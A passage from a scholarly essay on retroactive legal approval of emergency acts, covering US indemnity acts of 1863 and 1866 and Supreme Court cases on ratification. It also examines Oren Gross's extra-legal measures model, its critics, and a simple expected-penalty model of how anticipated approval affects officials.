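The act of 6 August did not clearly protect the officers who had arrested civilians, and some of those civilians sued. *Indemnity Act of 1863* (Randall, 1922) gives the example of Pierce Butler of Philadelphia, whom Cameron had held for about a month in 1861 on suspicion of taking a Confederate commission. Butler's writ reached Cameron as he was about to sail for Russia as American minister. Lincoln adopted the arrest as his own act and told the federal attorney to defend the case, which ended in its early stages. Edwin Stanton, Cameron's successor, reportedly said that if such cases succeeded he would be in prison for a thousand years.

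Even a valid suspension of the writ would not have protected these officers, just as suspension did not protect British ones. The Supreme Court later said in *Ex parte Milligan* that suspending the writ does not authorize arrests, although Lincoln had thought it did.

Congress passed an act of indemnity on 3 March 1863. The House rushed through a first version in an hour, and its later debate was mostly about the war in general. In the Senate, opponents talked all night. At about five in the morning the presiding officer called a voice vote, announced that the bill had passed, and refused to hear senators who said it had not. Senator Powell of Kentucky called this "jockeying". Eyre's Assembly had acted just as hastily, though its members were far more frightened.

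The act authorized the president to suspend habeas corpus anywhere in the United States for the rest of the rebellion. Civil War Months' *Final Legislation of the 37th U.S. Congress* (2023) calls this retroactive approval, but the clause states only that the president "is authorized" to suspend the writ and does not mention the earlier suspensions. Members could therefore vote for it whether or not they thought Lincoln already had the power. Thaddeus Stevens, who wrote the House's indemnity clause, doubted that he did. Randall infers that many supporters at least suspected the suspensions had been illegal, since otherwise nobody would have needed an indemnity.

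The fourth section made any order given by the president, or under his authority, a defence in every court to a lawsuit or prosecution over a search, seizure, arrest or imprisonment. The House had wanted to declare such cases void, but the Senate's version prevailed, and it required the officer to prove in court that he had acted on an order. The section was an indemnity rather than a ratification, because it did not declare the arrests lawful. It also covered orders given "at any time" during the rebellion, including future ones. An officer who made an arrest under such an order in 1864 knew beforehand that he would have a defence, so for the rest of the war the section worked much like advance authorization.

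The bill contained no good-faith clause. Thirty-seven representatives protested that it did not distinguish a zealous officer from a scoundrel and would encourage lawless violence. Other sections let defendants move their cases from state to federal courts and barred new suits after two years. An officer sued within the two years could still plead the order as a defense.

Some state judges refused to apply the act, and the worst conflict was in Kentucky, a slave state that had stayed in the Union. By September 1865 Kentuckians had about three thousand suits pending against Union officers. A grand jury indicted one officer for horse stealing because he had taken horses to chase guerrillas, while Kentucky's courts excused Confederates who had taken horses for their own army. Officers who had given travel passes to black people were charged with helping slaves escape. In February 1866 the state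 legislature forbade judges to dismiss a suit because the wrong had occurred under martial law or a suspension of habeas corpus.

These officers needed protection from hostile juries, but some plaintiffs had real grievances. In Vermont, far from the fighting, the army held a man for seven months without a warrant on a charge of persuading soldiers to desert. The act gave the officer who arrested him the same defence as the man who borrowed horses to chase guerrillas.

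Some state courts had insisted on an order from Lincoln himself, which few junior officers could produce. In May 1866 Congress extended the defence to orders from the Secretary of War or the local military commander, "written or verbal, general or specific", and allowed other evidence if the original order was lost. It also made state judges liable for damages if they continued a case after a defendant had moved it to a federal court. The broader defence must have made it very hard for a former prisoner to win, since an officer could now rely on a spoken order from his commander.

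Congress gave the victims nothing. Members considered an amendment that would have let victims still sue and made the United States pay the damages. Opponents said that it would cost too much, that juries would be generous with public money, and that an officer might put up a weak defence and share the award with the plaintiff. Randall thinks the government should have paid, because this would have indemnified the officers in the true sense and let the victims keep their remedy. His argument is convincing, because a government lawyer could have taken over the defence to prevent collusion, as the federal attorney in Philadelphia did in Butler's case.

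### The captured ships

Congress had said that its approval had the same effect as authorizing Lincoln beforehand. The courts had to decide whether that approval could take away other people's property. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Prize Cases* (December term, 1862) concerned ships and cargoes that the navy had seized under the blockade. The owners argued that Lincoln lacked the power to order the blockade because Congress had not declared war.

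Justice Grier, writing for the majority, held that Lincoln needed no ratification. He reasoned that war is a fact and that the president had to meet this one "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name". The acts of 1795 and 1807 let Lincoln use force against an insurrection, and once the insurrection had grown into a civil war, the law of nations allowed a blockade. Grier added that if Lincoln had needed the consent of Congress, the act of August 1861 had "operated to perfectly cure the defect."

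Senator Bayard of Delaware had already attacked that idea. The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time or increase the punishment afterwards. Bayard said that if a ship sailed into a Southern port in May, when the blockade had no legal force, Congress could not make the owner forfeit the ship by validating the blockade in August. Nobody in Congress answered him. According to Casebriefs, the dissenting judges in the *Prize Cases* agreed that ratifying the seizures was ex post facto. Grier replied that the objection might have some weight in a criminal trial but had none in a court applying international law.

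Currie finds this reply inadequate, and unnecessary given the majority's first holding. Bayard's objection is a good one, because the owner lost his ship for disobeying an order that, on this assumption, bound nobody at the time. Grier could answer that the capture of property in war is not a criminal punishment, but the effect on the owner would have been much the same.

The ex post facto objection fails against an ordinary act of indemnity. Senator Edmunds raised it against the indemnity legislation in 1866, but Randall explains that the ban protects people from punishment under a law passed after they acted, whereas an indemnity frees an officer from punishment or damages. The victim loses a lawsuit, which may be unjust, but he is not convicted of anything. Congress can therefore forgive an officer for enforcing an unauthorized order, but it probably cannot jail a citizen for disobeying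 one before Congress ratified it.

International law also limits what ratification can do. Grier said that the navy could lawfully capture a neutral ship only if a war existed in fact and the owner knew or had notice of the blockade. Congress can supply a president's missing authority under American law, but it cannot make a war exist on a date when there was none, or give a British shipowner notice of a blockade after the navy has taken his ship. It helped the government that Lincoln had announced the blockade publicly and that Queen Victoria had proclaimed Britain's neutrality on 13 May.

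### The landlord in St. Louis

Twenty years later, in *Mitchell v. Clark*, decided on 3 March 1884, the U.S. Supreme Court gave indemnity acts a very wide effect. During the war General Schofield had ordered his men to seize debts and other intangible property in St. Louis, Missouri, a state that had stayed in the Union. A warehouse tenant there obeyed and paid his rent to the army, and the landlord then sued him for it. The court ruled against the landlord because he had sued after the two-year limit in the act of 1863. It held that Congress could set such a limit for any case that a party could move to a federal court, and that state courts had to obey it.

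The judges said that an act which "in effect ratifies what has been done" and bars suits over it was valid "so far as Congress could have conferred such authority before". They described such statutes as ordinary acts of indemnity that all governments pass when they need them. They did not decide whether Schofield had been entitled to the rent.

Justice Field dissented. He accepted that Congress could protect people who had invaded private rights under pressing necessity. But in St. Louis the courts were open, and one loyal citizen simply owed another rent. He said a war in one part of the country did not suspend constitutional guarantees elsewhere. Willoughby makes a similar criticism in *The Constitutional Law of the United States*. He agrees that Congress may bar suits over acts it could have authorized, but objects that the court justified the seizure by legislative approval alone, without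 asking whether the seizure was necessary.

Field and Willoughby were right to worry about the landlord, but the tenant also had a fair case. He had already paid soldiers he was in no position to refuse, and would have had to pay again if he lost. The treasury had received the money and could have paid it to the landlord, much as Randall proposed for people who were falsely imprisoned.

### The Philippine duties

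The *Heinszen* case of 1907 tested ratification where the courts had already ruled against the government. In July 1898, during the war with Spain, the president ordered customs duties in the Philippines, which American forces were occupying. He could do this as commander in chief while the islands were foreign territory. Spain then ceded them to the United States by a treaty that took effect in April 1899. After that, only Congress could impose the duties, but officials kept collecting them until March 1902.

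Importers sued to recover the duties they had paid. The government replied that Congress had ratified the duties in a general act of July 1902. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1905, and again on 28 May 1906, because the act was too ambiguous. It would not assume that Congress had meant to defeat pending lawsuits unless Congress clearly said so. A month later Congress passed a second act, which named the duties, the islands, the goods and the end date, and ratified both the imposition and the collection of the duties. In Heinszen's case, the judges agreed that the new wording could not have been clearer.

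By this standard, the act of August 1861 clearly ratified the increase in the army but did not clearly ratify the suspension of habeas corpus. If Merryman had sued for false imprisonment and the government had relied on that act, he would have had a strong reply.

Justice White relied on the agency maxim from *Mattingly*, treating Congress as the principal and the officials who collected the duties as its agents. He added that ratification works only where "rights of third persons have not intervened." The importers argued that Congress could not have delegated its taxing power to the president, and so could not ratify his use of it. White accepted this inference but answered that Congress has wider power to delegate in a territory such as the Philippines. The same argument might succeed against a tax inside the United States if Congress had given the president no rules to follow.

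The importers also claimed that their right to a refund was property, which the Fifth Amendment protects. White replied that Congress could have authorized the duties when the officials collected them, and therefore had a right to ratify them from that moment. On this view, Congress could always have canceled the importers' claim. The argument is rather circular, since any claim against an official looks weak if it is defined from the start as subject to ratification. Two judges dissented. Justice Harlan agreed with the result for the simpler reason that Congress had withdrawn its consent to suits against the United States over these duties.

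The comparison with agency works best where the agent made a deal. The Massachusetts private accepted the War Department's offer, and ratification gave him what he had been promised. The comparison works less well where an official has taken money or liberty from someone who never agreed to deal with him. In private law, an employer who adopts his agent's wrongful act usually becomes liable for it. When Congress protected Lincoln's officers, it took the benefit of their acts but left the people they had arrested to bear the harm.

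### Ratification after a defeat in court

*Heinszen* shows that Congress can ratify a president's act even after he has lost in court because no statute supported it. Judges will then ask whether Congress could have authorized the act when the president did it. They will not ask whether the president had a good reason or, as Samuel Dana did in 1807, whether Congress would have authorized the act.

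Suppose an American health secretary had ordered the seizure of the drug, and a court had held the seizure illegal because no statute allowed it. Congress could then pass an act approving that particular seizure. A vague budget clause or a general expression of support would probably not be enough. A clear act would defeat the wholesaler's suit for trespass, but not his claim to be paid for the drug.

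The owner would be in a stronger position if he had already won a final judgment. White quoted the jurist Thomas Cooley's rule that a court must apply the law as it stands "when the judgment is rendered", which favours Congress while a case is pending and the owner once it is over. The Supreme Court had also protected a plaintiff who had won before a jury in *The Justices v. Murray*, an earlier case about the 1863 act. A New York jury had found against a federal marshal named Murray, who had no evidence for his claim that the president had ordered an arrest. The act would have let him retry the facts before a second jury in a federal court. The court held this provision void because the Seventh Amendment forbids federal courts to re-examine a jury's findings in that way.

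Congress could not make the health secretary's actions lawful if the court had found that they violated a constitutional right that also binds Congress. For example, if her officers had searched private homes for the drug without the warrants the Fourth Amendment requires, no later statute could make the searches lawful. Congress could still pay any damages a court awarded against the officers.

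## Should officials break the law openly and submit to public judgment?

According to Gross, presidents since Lincoln have almost always defended emergency measures by claiming that the Constitution already gave them the power, as Lincoln did in defending his suspension of habeas corpus. Gross thinks an official in an extreme case should instead admit that she broke the law. His extra-legal measures model describes how she should do this and how the public should judge her.

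Gross published the model in 2003, when many countries were adopting new security laws after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several of his examples come from Israel, where he was a legal officer in the army from 1986 to 1991, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Oren Gross*.

### Business as usual and accommodation

Some judges and scholars hold that ordinary law should apply unchanged in an emergency, a position that Gross calls "business as usual". Its classic statement is Justice David Davis's opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). A military commission had convicted Lambdin Milligan, a civilian from Indiana, although Indiana had stayed in the Union. The Supreme Court ordered his release, and Davis wrote that the Constitution binds rulers and people "equally in war and in peace".

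Defenders of this position fear that if the law allows one emergency exception, officials will soon want others. Gross replies that the rule fails when it is most needed. The court decided Milligan's case a year after the war had ended, but during the war it had refused to help Clement Vallandigham, whose case was very similar. Frightened governments do whatever they think necessary, and if the law makes no allowance for this, people learn that officials ignore the law.

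Gross gives an example from Israel, where officers of the General Security Service used illegal force on Palestinian suspects while the state pretended that ordinary law applied. In 1987 a commission of inquiry under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, called this sort of pretence hypocrisy. Its own solution was to let interrogators use moderate physical pressure.

That was a form of accommodation, which means stretching existing law to meet an emergency or building emergency exceptions into it. Judges can read the law more generously to the government. Legislators can amend ordinary laws or pass special emergency statutes, and a president can claim emergency powers that the constitution does not mention. The government can then act quickly without breaking the law.

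Gross objects that these temporary powers tend to become permanent. In the 1970s a U.S. Senate committee found that the country had been in an almost continuous state of emergency since 1933, with nearly 470 emergency laws still in force. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, and McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, notes that its government relied on this to issue COVID-19 regulations. *Permanent Emergency*, an article comparing several constitutions, describes Israel's renewals as increasingly routine but gives Germany as a partial counterexample, because the German constitution provides more deliberately for ending an emergency. If careful drafting can end emergency powers on time, Gross's objection applies to badly designed emergency laws, not to accommodation in general.

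### From the illegal act to the verdict

The extra-legal measures model applies only in extreme cases, when an official believes she must break the law to protect the public from calamity. Gross had wars, rebellions and terrorism in mind, and he set aside natural disasters and economic crises. He also put off defining when an official may properly use the model. This leaves a serious gap, because most people would accept that an official may break the law if the need is great enough, but would disagree about how great it must be. The health minister, who had time to wait for a statute, would fail any version of the test, but few real cases are so clear.

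Gross asks the official to act for the public good and then to disclose openly and fully what she did, including that it was illegal. An official who describes her act in detail but claims it was lawful has not done this, because the public would then be judging a legal argument rather than an admitted breach of the law.

The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, what should happen to the official. She may have to resign or stand trial, and her victims may sue her. If the public approves, the legislature can pass an act of indemnity, or voters can re-elect a leader after a campaign in which the lawbreaking was a major issue. Gross calls both of these ratification, a much wider use of the word than the legal one. The difference matters because winning an election gives her no defence if a victim sues. Prosecutors can also decline to charge her, a jury can acquit her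 against the evidence, and the head of state can pardon her.

Under Gross's proposal, an official remains liable under ordinary law if the public reaches no decision, whereas Locke treated silence as consent. Gross insists on an explicit verdict because general permission given in advance lets people avoid responsibility for what the government does in their name. Citizens who had to decide whether to forgive torture cannot later say they did not know about it. He also expects officials to be more cautious when they cannot be sure of the verdict.

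### Dirty hands

Gross separates two questions that he thinks Locke treated as one. The "obvious question" is what to do, and Gross would answer it by choosing the act that does the most good for the most people. The "tragic question", which he takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is whether any available act is free of serious moral wrong. When none is, an official can make the best choice and still do wrong.

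In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted people who keep to their principles whatever happens with politicians who answer for the consequences of what they do. As Gross reads him, a political leader must be ready to violate even fundamental principles for the good of the community, and may still suffer for doing so.

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, took up the problem in a 1973 essay on "dirty hands". His best-known example is a newly elected leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. A private person with strong principles would refuse to give the order, and an unscrupulous politician would give it and pretend he had done nothing wrong. Walzer's moral politician gives the order and admits that it was wrong, so people can recognise him "by his dirty hands".

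Many philosophers find this incoherent. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effect on everyone's well-being, would say that if torturing the rebel was the leader's best option, he did nothing wrong and has nothing to feel guilty about. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong would say he should have refused. The usual answer to both is that a duty can survive the decision to override it. If there had been no other way to save the patients, the health minister would have been right to take the drug, but she would still have owed the wholesaler his £2 million. Gross cites the philosopher Robert Nozick for a similar point, that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make amends.

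Walzer wrote that if society could enforce its moral rules, "We would honor him for the good he has done" and also punish him for the bad. Gross wants an actual procedure that can do this. The law stays as it was, a court can hold the official liable, and the public can then decide whether to relieve him. In 1804, for example, the Supreme Court held Captain George Little liable for seizing a Danish ship, and Congress later repaid him the damages without declaring the seizure lawful. (He is an imperfect example, because he was following the president's instructions and did not set out to break the law.)

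Gross describes the repayment as a moral vindication of Little as well as a financial one. This seems to overstate what public approval can do. A legislature can release an official from liability, but it has no standing to forgive him on behalf of the person he wronged. Jamaica's Assembly could end Alexander Phillips's lawsuit against Governor Eyre, but the decision to forgive Eyre still belonged to Phillips.

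### The ticking bomb

Gross illustrates the model with a case much like Walzer's. The police are holding a woman who has planted a massive bomb in a busy shopping mall. It may explode at any moment, there may be no time to evacuate, and thousands of people could die. The police are certain that only torture will make her reveal where the bomb is, and confident that she will then tell the truth. Gross assumes that they will torture her whether or not the law allows it.

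After torturing someone, the police might deny it, call it something milder, or argue that necessity made it lawful. They might also have asked a judge beforehand for a "torture warrant", an idea associated with the lawyer Alan Dershowitz. Each of these approaches either hides the torture or makes it legal. Under the extra-legal measures model, the ban on torture stays absolute. The officer breaks it, reports that she broke it and risks prosecution, and the public decides whether to excuse her. No court has to rule that torture can be lawful, so the next officer has no ruling to cite. Gross later called this combination of an absolute ban and occasional disobedience "pragmatic absolutism". He adds that approval at home would not protect the officer everywhere, because international law also bans torture without exception and a foreign court could still try her.

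The case depends heavily on what the police are supposed to know. Suppose instead that they are 80 per cent sure they have the right woman. If she is, there is an 80 per cent chance that she knows where the bomb is now, since an accomplice may have moved it, and an even chance that torture will make her reveal this in time. Torturing her then has about a one in three chance of finding the bomb (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), and there is a one in five chance that she is the wrong person. With thousands of lives at stake, some people would still want the officer to go ahead, but the answer is no longer obvious. Gross accepts in a footnote that all of his assumptions are open to challenge, and says that the public would probably discuss them when it judged the police, but that would happen only after the police had tortured her.

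The example also leaves out the preparation that comes before the emergency. The philosopher David Luban has argued that real torture is an organised practice, with training, guidelines and superiors who approve the methods. A security service that wanted its officers to get the truth out of a prisoner within minutes would have to prepare them in advance, when there is no emergency to excuse it. Finally, the public will be tempted to judge by the result. An officer who finds the bomb will probably be treated as a hero, while one who tortures an innocent woman on equally good evidence may go to prison.

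### Would an official confess?

Nothing in the model forces officials to disclose what they did, and Gross admits in another footnote that they may decide to override the duty to disclose too. The most honest officials run the greatest risk, because an interrogator who tells the truth gives the prosecutor the evidence for a trial she might never have faced if she had kept quiet. Lincoln kept quiet about the $2 million, and Jefferson confessed his doubts about Louisiana only in private.

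Gross returned to the burden on officials in *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2008). The chapter opens with the worry that this burden would be so heavy that people would act only in extraordinary circumstances, and with the reply "of course yes, that's the point." The reply is a good answer to the fear that officials will break the law too readily, but a heavier burden also gives officials who have already broken the law a stronger reason to hide it.

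A legislature could reduce the problem by refusing approval to anyone who conceals the act or delays reporting it, and by making concealment a separate offence. Journalists and courts also expose some officials who stay silent, as the Court of Appeal exposed the illegality of the Irish deportations in 1923. None of this would persuade an official to report the act if they were confident that nobody would find out.

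A government that cannot hide its act can still claim that it was legal. This difficulty arises in applying the model to relations between states, which Gross took up in 2015 in *Applying the extra-legal measures model to humanitarian interventions*. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, uses the model to explain how governments reacted to air strikes on Syria. The United States attacked a Syrian airfield in April 2017, and a year later it struck three government sites with Britain and France. Both attacks responded to the reported use of chemical weapons. Most legal scholars thought the strikes illegal because the United Nations Security Council had not authorised them and the attackers were not defending themselves.

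Westbrook has other governments, rather than Gross's public, judge the illegal act. After the 2018 strikes, 35 states expressed political support and 12 called the strikes unlawful. Many supporters described the strikes as a justified response to chemical weapons and did not mention their legality. Westbrook reads this as approving an illegal act in an exceptional case while leaving the general ban on the use of force intact.

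The reading is plausible for the supporters but fits the attackers less well. Britain asserted that the 2018 strikes were lawful, and Westbrook quotes no admission from Britain's allies that they were unlawful. The 35 supporters also included the United States and France, which were in effect approving their own conduct.

### Could the public approve an atrocity?

The public might approve something monstrous, and Gross has no rule to stop it. He considers protecting certain rights from any vote, but thinks this would contradict a theory that leaves the verdict to the people. He relies instead on the American judge Learned Hand's remark that when liberty dies in people's hearts, no constitution or court can save it.

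This answer is too quick, partly for reasons Gross gives elsewhere in the same article. Vivid memories of one attack make people overestimate the chance of another, and strong fear can make them ignore probability altogether. They also accept harsh measures more easily if they expect the government to use them only on outsiders. People can therefore value their own liberty highly and still approve of an official who has crushed somebody else's, as the legislatures of Jamaica in 1865 and South Africa in 1961 did.

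Gross replies that the public judges officials after the crisis, when it is under less pressure. *Milligan* partly supports him, since the Supreme Court was much bolder once the war was over. But Gross sets no minimum delay, and Eyre obtained his indemnity while martial law was still in force. A delay also would not have helped the victims at Sharpeville, who had no vote.

A legislature could answer much of this objection by holding an inquiry before it votes and by refusing to indemnify acts such as torture and the killing of prisoners. The United States already has a similar limit, because Congress cannot ratify what it could not have authorized. Gross could accept such limits and keep most of his model, but the officer in the ticking-bomb case would then have to hope for a sympathetic jury or a pardon.

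### Contagion and precedent

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), a case about illegal wiretapping, Justice Louis Brandeis warned that the government teaches the whole people by its example and that "crime is contagious." Citizens who see officials break the law may feel free to do the same. Officials who have enjoyed extra power may want to keep it, and may claim that the emergency continues or that a new one is coming.

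Gross, who quotes Brandeis, answers with Jefferson's point that an admitted breach leaves the rule in place. He thinks people lose more respect for the law when a government can legalize whatever it wants to do. He also expects officials to feel uneasy about acting illegally, especially in a country with an old and respected constitution. That condition limits the model considerably. The French political thinker Benjamin Constant, whom Gross cites, believed that an old constitution could survive a brief suspension in a great emergency but that any suspension would end a new one. Even in an old democracy, if the legislature forgives officials every time they confess, people may reasonably conclude that the law doesn't apply to officials.

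Gross wants to keep emergency measures outside the law mainly so that they do not become legal precedents. He relies on Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Jackson wrote that a military order was unlikely to outlast the emergency, but that a judgment upholding it would remain "like a loaded weapon" for any later government to use.

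Approval afterwards can also set a precedent, because the next official will know that the legislature forgave the last one. Gross concedes that an emergency measure may become a political precedent, and even that public approval might informally amend the constitution. But he points out that the public would have to take part in any such change, and that the next official would still be breaking the law and would have to seek approval again. This matters in court, but it mattered much less to the directors of the Bank of England, who by 1866 could be fairly sure of an indemnity.

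### The victim's side

McCardle objects that Gross takes a utilitarian ethic for granted when he tells officials to promote "the greatest good for the greatest number of people." Many citizens believe that rights limit what a government may do even for a good result, or that liberty and security can't be measured on the same scale and so can't simply be traded against each other. Calculating total well-being also ignores who is harmed, and in an emergency this is often an ethnic, religious or political minority. McCardle argues that a state whose citizens hold many moral views should not base its emergency powers on one disputed theory.

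The objection is about half right. Gross uses utilitarian reasoning to decide what the official should do, but a strict utilitarian would see no point in asking the tragic question, since he would not recognise a wrong that remains after the best choice. Gross also draws on philosophers such as Charles Fried, who treats rights as binding in ordinary cases but thinks it would be fanatical to respect them if a whole nation would perish. Gross could drop the calculation and require officials to meet Fried's much stricter test. In the model as he wrote it, however, the official calculates first, and the minority can object only after she has acted.

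McCardle also argues that the model hurts victims of state abuse, who need a court to declare with final authority that officials violated their rights. If people come to treat the legislature's later verdict as the one that counts, the court's judgment will do much less to restore the victims' dignity. Gross says that approval need not prevent victims from getting compensation, which answers part of the objection. Congress relieved Captain Little without taking anything from the ship's owners, but most of the British and colonial acts of indemnity ended the victim's claim.

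### Can the law govern an emergency?

Other critics think Gross gave up on the law too soon. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, argues that the law has enough moral resources to guide a government even when it is under great stress. He distinguishes the rule of law from mere rule *by* law, in which officials can point to a statute for whatever they do. The rule of law also requires them to respect principles such as individual liberty, and he expects ministers and legislators to join judges in upholding it.

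He objects that the extra-legal measures model creates a "legal black hole", a space in which officials act without legal control. McCardle traces the underlying argument to Dyzenhaus's *Schmitt v. Dicey* (2006), and through him to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that a state consists entirely of its law. On this view, an official who steps outside the law no longer acts for the state and has no authority over anyone.

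Carl Schmitt, named in that title, was a German legal theorist and supporter of the Nazis who held that law cannot govern an emergency. Dyzenhaus thinks that several American theories written after 2001 end up supporting him. Gross rejects Schmitt's conclusion. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2006) also distinguishes the model from political realism, which treats law as mostly irrelevant to how states act. Its example of a realist is the American statesman Dean Acheson, who said of the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba that "The survival of states is not a matter of law."

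This seems a fair answer to the charge of a black hole. The officer in the ticking-bomb case has broken the law, but the law still applies to her and a court can try her. The charge is stronger once the legislature has passed an indemnity, especially a broad one like Natal's, because the courts can then do very little for the person she tortured.

Dyzenhaus acknowledges that the record of judges in emergencies, which he calls dismal at worst and ambiguous at best, poses difficulties for his position. In 1964 South Africa's highest court refused to order the police to allow reading and writing materials to Albie Sachs, an opponent of apartheid whom they were holding for interrogation. The judges relied partly on *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), in which the House of Lords had accepted a British minister's word that he had reason to detain a man in wartime. Dyzenhaus believes the South African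 decision encouraged the security forces to think they could torture detainees with impunity. He takes hope from the few judges who resisted, such as Lord Atkin in his *Liversidge* dissent, because they showed that the law could support a different answer.

The same history gives some support to Gross, who would rather officials admit an illegality than judges approve it. Dyzenhaus himself says that judges may make things worse when they claim to be upholding the rule of law but the government has only a statute to support it.

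McCardle proposes a compromise in which officials may violate a statute if a court finds that they followed fundamental constitutional principles. The victim would get a final ruling from a judge. But the court would have to explain why violating the statute was justified, and the next government could use that explanation as a precedent, which is what Jackson feared in *Korematsu*.

The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar disputes an assumption behind much of this debate, that normal times and emergencies are separate conditions with separate rules. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), she argues that governments weigh order against rights every day, and that only those same values can justify emergency powers. In her view, rights keep their moral force in a crisis even when the government overrides them, and officials still face informal restraints as well as legal ones.

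Gross is particularly open to this criticism because he spends much of his article arguing that emergencies and normal times are not clearly separate. *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary* (2024) cites him for this argument. Gross admits that his own model relies on distinguishing the two, but hopes officials will use the model too rarely for this to do much harm.

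### Leaving it to politics

Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, came close to Gross's position in a 2003 article on *Korematsu*, suggesting that it might be better for officials to use emergency powers openly outside the constitution than for judges to rationalize those powers as constitutional. In a later chapter on what he called the political constitution of emergency powers, he relied more on politics than on the courts to control them. Legislators can hold hearings, cut off money and refuse to renew a power during the emergency, whereas under Gross's approach the public judges officials only at the end. But legislators from the president's own party may be reluctant to do any of this.

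Two other American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, defend accommodation and trust the executive much more. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which McCardle quotes, they treat liberty and security as goods that a government should balance to maximise "the aggregate welfare of the population". They want judges to defer to the executive in an emergency. Gross's main complaint about accommodation is that emergency powers usually outlast the crisis, but Posner and Vermeule doubt this. They would legalise coercive interrogation under strict rules, much as the law regulates police shootings, rather than outlaw it and then forgive the officers who use it.

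In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule argued that the law does little to restrain a modern president and that the main restraint is politics. A president needs public support, and may have to reassure people by appointing opponents to important posts or letting independent bodies examine what he does. If this is right, a confession of illegality matters less than Gross supposes, because voters will judge the president by whether his action worked and whether they trust him.

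Gross partly agrees. He accepts that the public's political and moral judgments are the chief restraint on people in power, and adds its legal judgments. But an election is a crude way to judge one act, since voters also weigh the economy and other issues, and a president in his last term will not face them again. A police interrogator never faces voters, so the threat of a lawsuit or trial is likely to matter much more to her.

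## When would the hope of approval restrain officials, and when would it embolden them?

An interrogator has less reason to fear a lawsuit or a trial if she expects the legislature to protect her afterwards. But Gross thinks approval afterwards can still restrain officials, because they cannot be sure of getting it. The public may decide in hindsight that the danger was smaller than the official believed, or that she could have met it lawfully. It may also judge wrongly. Gross concludes that this uncertainty makes acting illegally significantly riskier for officials, but still lets them act "where the stakes are sufficiently high."

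He adds that the more important the values an official violates, the less certain of approval she should be. But an official can have a better reason for violating an important right than for violating a minor one. Uncertainty restrains the right people only if officials with good reasons have a better chance of approval than those without.

### A simple model

A simple model illustrates this. The model is not Gross's, and its numbers are made up. Let S be the total penalty an official faces if the legislature refuses to approve her act, including damages, legal fees, loss of office and perhaps prison. Let r be the chance that the legislature approves, in which case she faces no penalty. Her expected penalty, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − r) × S.

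Suppose that S is 100 and that the health minister could face either of two situations. In the first, the hospitals will run out of the drug in two days and Parliament cannot meet for a month, so she is justified in seizing it. In the second, she could get a statute within the week, so she is not justified. In both situations, seizing the drug is worth 50 to her because the public admires ministers who act, so she will seize it whenever her expected penalty is below 50.

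If the legislature approves 90 per cent of justified acts and 20 per cent of unjustified ones, her expected penalty is 10 for the justified seizure and 80 for the unjustified one. She makes only the justified seizure, which is the result Gross hopes for, even though she considers only her own interests.

If the legislature approves 90 per cent of both kinds, the penalties are 10 and 10. She seizes the drug in both situations, and the prospect of judgment restrains nobody. If it approves only 20 per cent of both, the penalties are 80 and 80, and she leaves the drug in the warehouse even when patients will die without it. Gross recognizes this last danger and suggests in a footnote that society may be better off not fully enforcing the law in every case, because incomplete enforcement encourages officials to break the law when they should.

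Uncertainty alone does not help. If the legislature decided by tossing a coin, the outcome would be as uncertain as possible, but the expected penalty would be 50 for both seizures. The difference between the two expected penalties equals the gap between the approval rates multiplied by S. That difference is 70 in the first case and zero in all the others.

A heavier sanction cannot substitute for a difference in approval rates between the two kinds of seizure. If the legislature approves 90 per cent of both kinds and S rises to 1,000, the expected penalty for each rises to 100, and the minister makes neither seizure. If approval is certain, S has no effect. Cooter and Gilbert (2022) similarly note in *Public Law and Economics* that tripling the fine for an ordinary offence deters nobody when the chance of enforcement is zero.

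This weakens Gross's comparison of approval afterwards to the American government's practice of paying the damages that courts award against its officials. He concedes that the government now pays almost automatically, but thinks the basic logic of deterring officials through personal liability survives. In the model it does not, because automatic payment reduces the expected penalty in damages to zero.

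A narrow gap between the two approval rates also makes the right sanction very hard to set. With approval rates of 90 and 20 per cent, any S between 62.5 and 500 would stop the unjustified seizure and permit the justified one. With rates of 60 and 50 per cent, S would have to fall between 100 and 125. No legislature could control the sanction that precisely, since it depends partly on juries, voters and the official's savings.

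### Prices and sanctions

To support his claim that uncertainty raises the cost of illegality, Gross cites *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), an article by the Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, explains that Cooter defines a price as money people must pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. When an activity has a price, doing slightly more of it costs slightly more, so people weigh the benefit against the cost. But someone who goes even one step over a legal line faces the full sanction.

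Cooter argues that people respond differently to sanctions and prices. Most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people, so a moderate change in their size or frequency makes little difference. Moving the line between legal and illegal conduct affects many more people. A small change in a price can change the decision of anyone who was close to indifferent.

Predictable approval can turn a sanction into something like a price for breaking the law. If a minister knows that Parliament approves nine illegal acts in ten, whatever the reason for them, her expected penalty is a tenth of the full one, and she can decide whether the headlines from an illegal seizure are worth it. The law still forbids the seizure, but such a small expected penalty gives her little reason to obey.

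Cooter's distinction also suggests that legislatures could do better by telling officials in advance which acts they will not approve. Parliament could announce, for example, that it will never indemnify a minister who had time to ask for a statute. If ministers believed this, it would probably influence them more than a fall in the approval rate from 30 to 20 per cent, because they would know when indemnity was ruled out.

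Cooter thinks governments should use prices when they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people should do but cannot measure the harm. The drug has a market value of £2 million, so a government could sensibly let ministers take medicine in an emergency and pay for it. Nobody can reliably measure the harm done by torture, and Cooter does not think people should be able to buy the right to every kind of misconduct.

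### Officials who hide what they did

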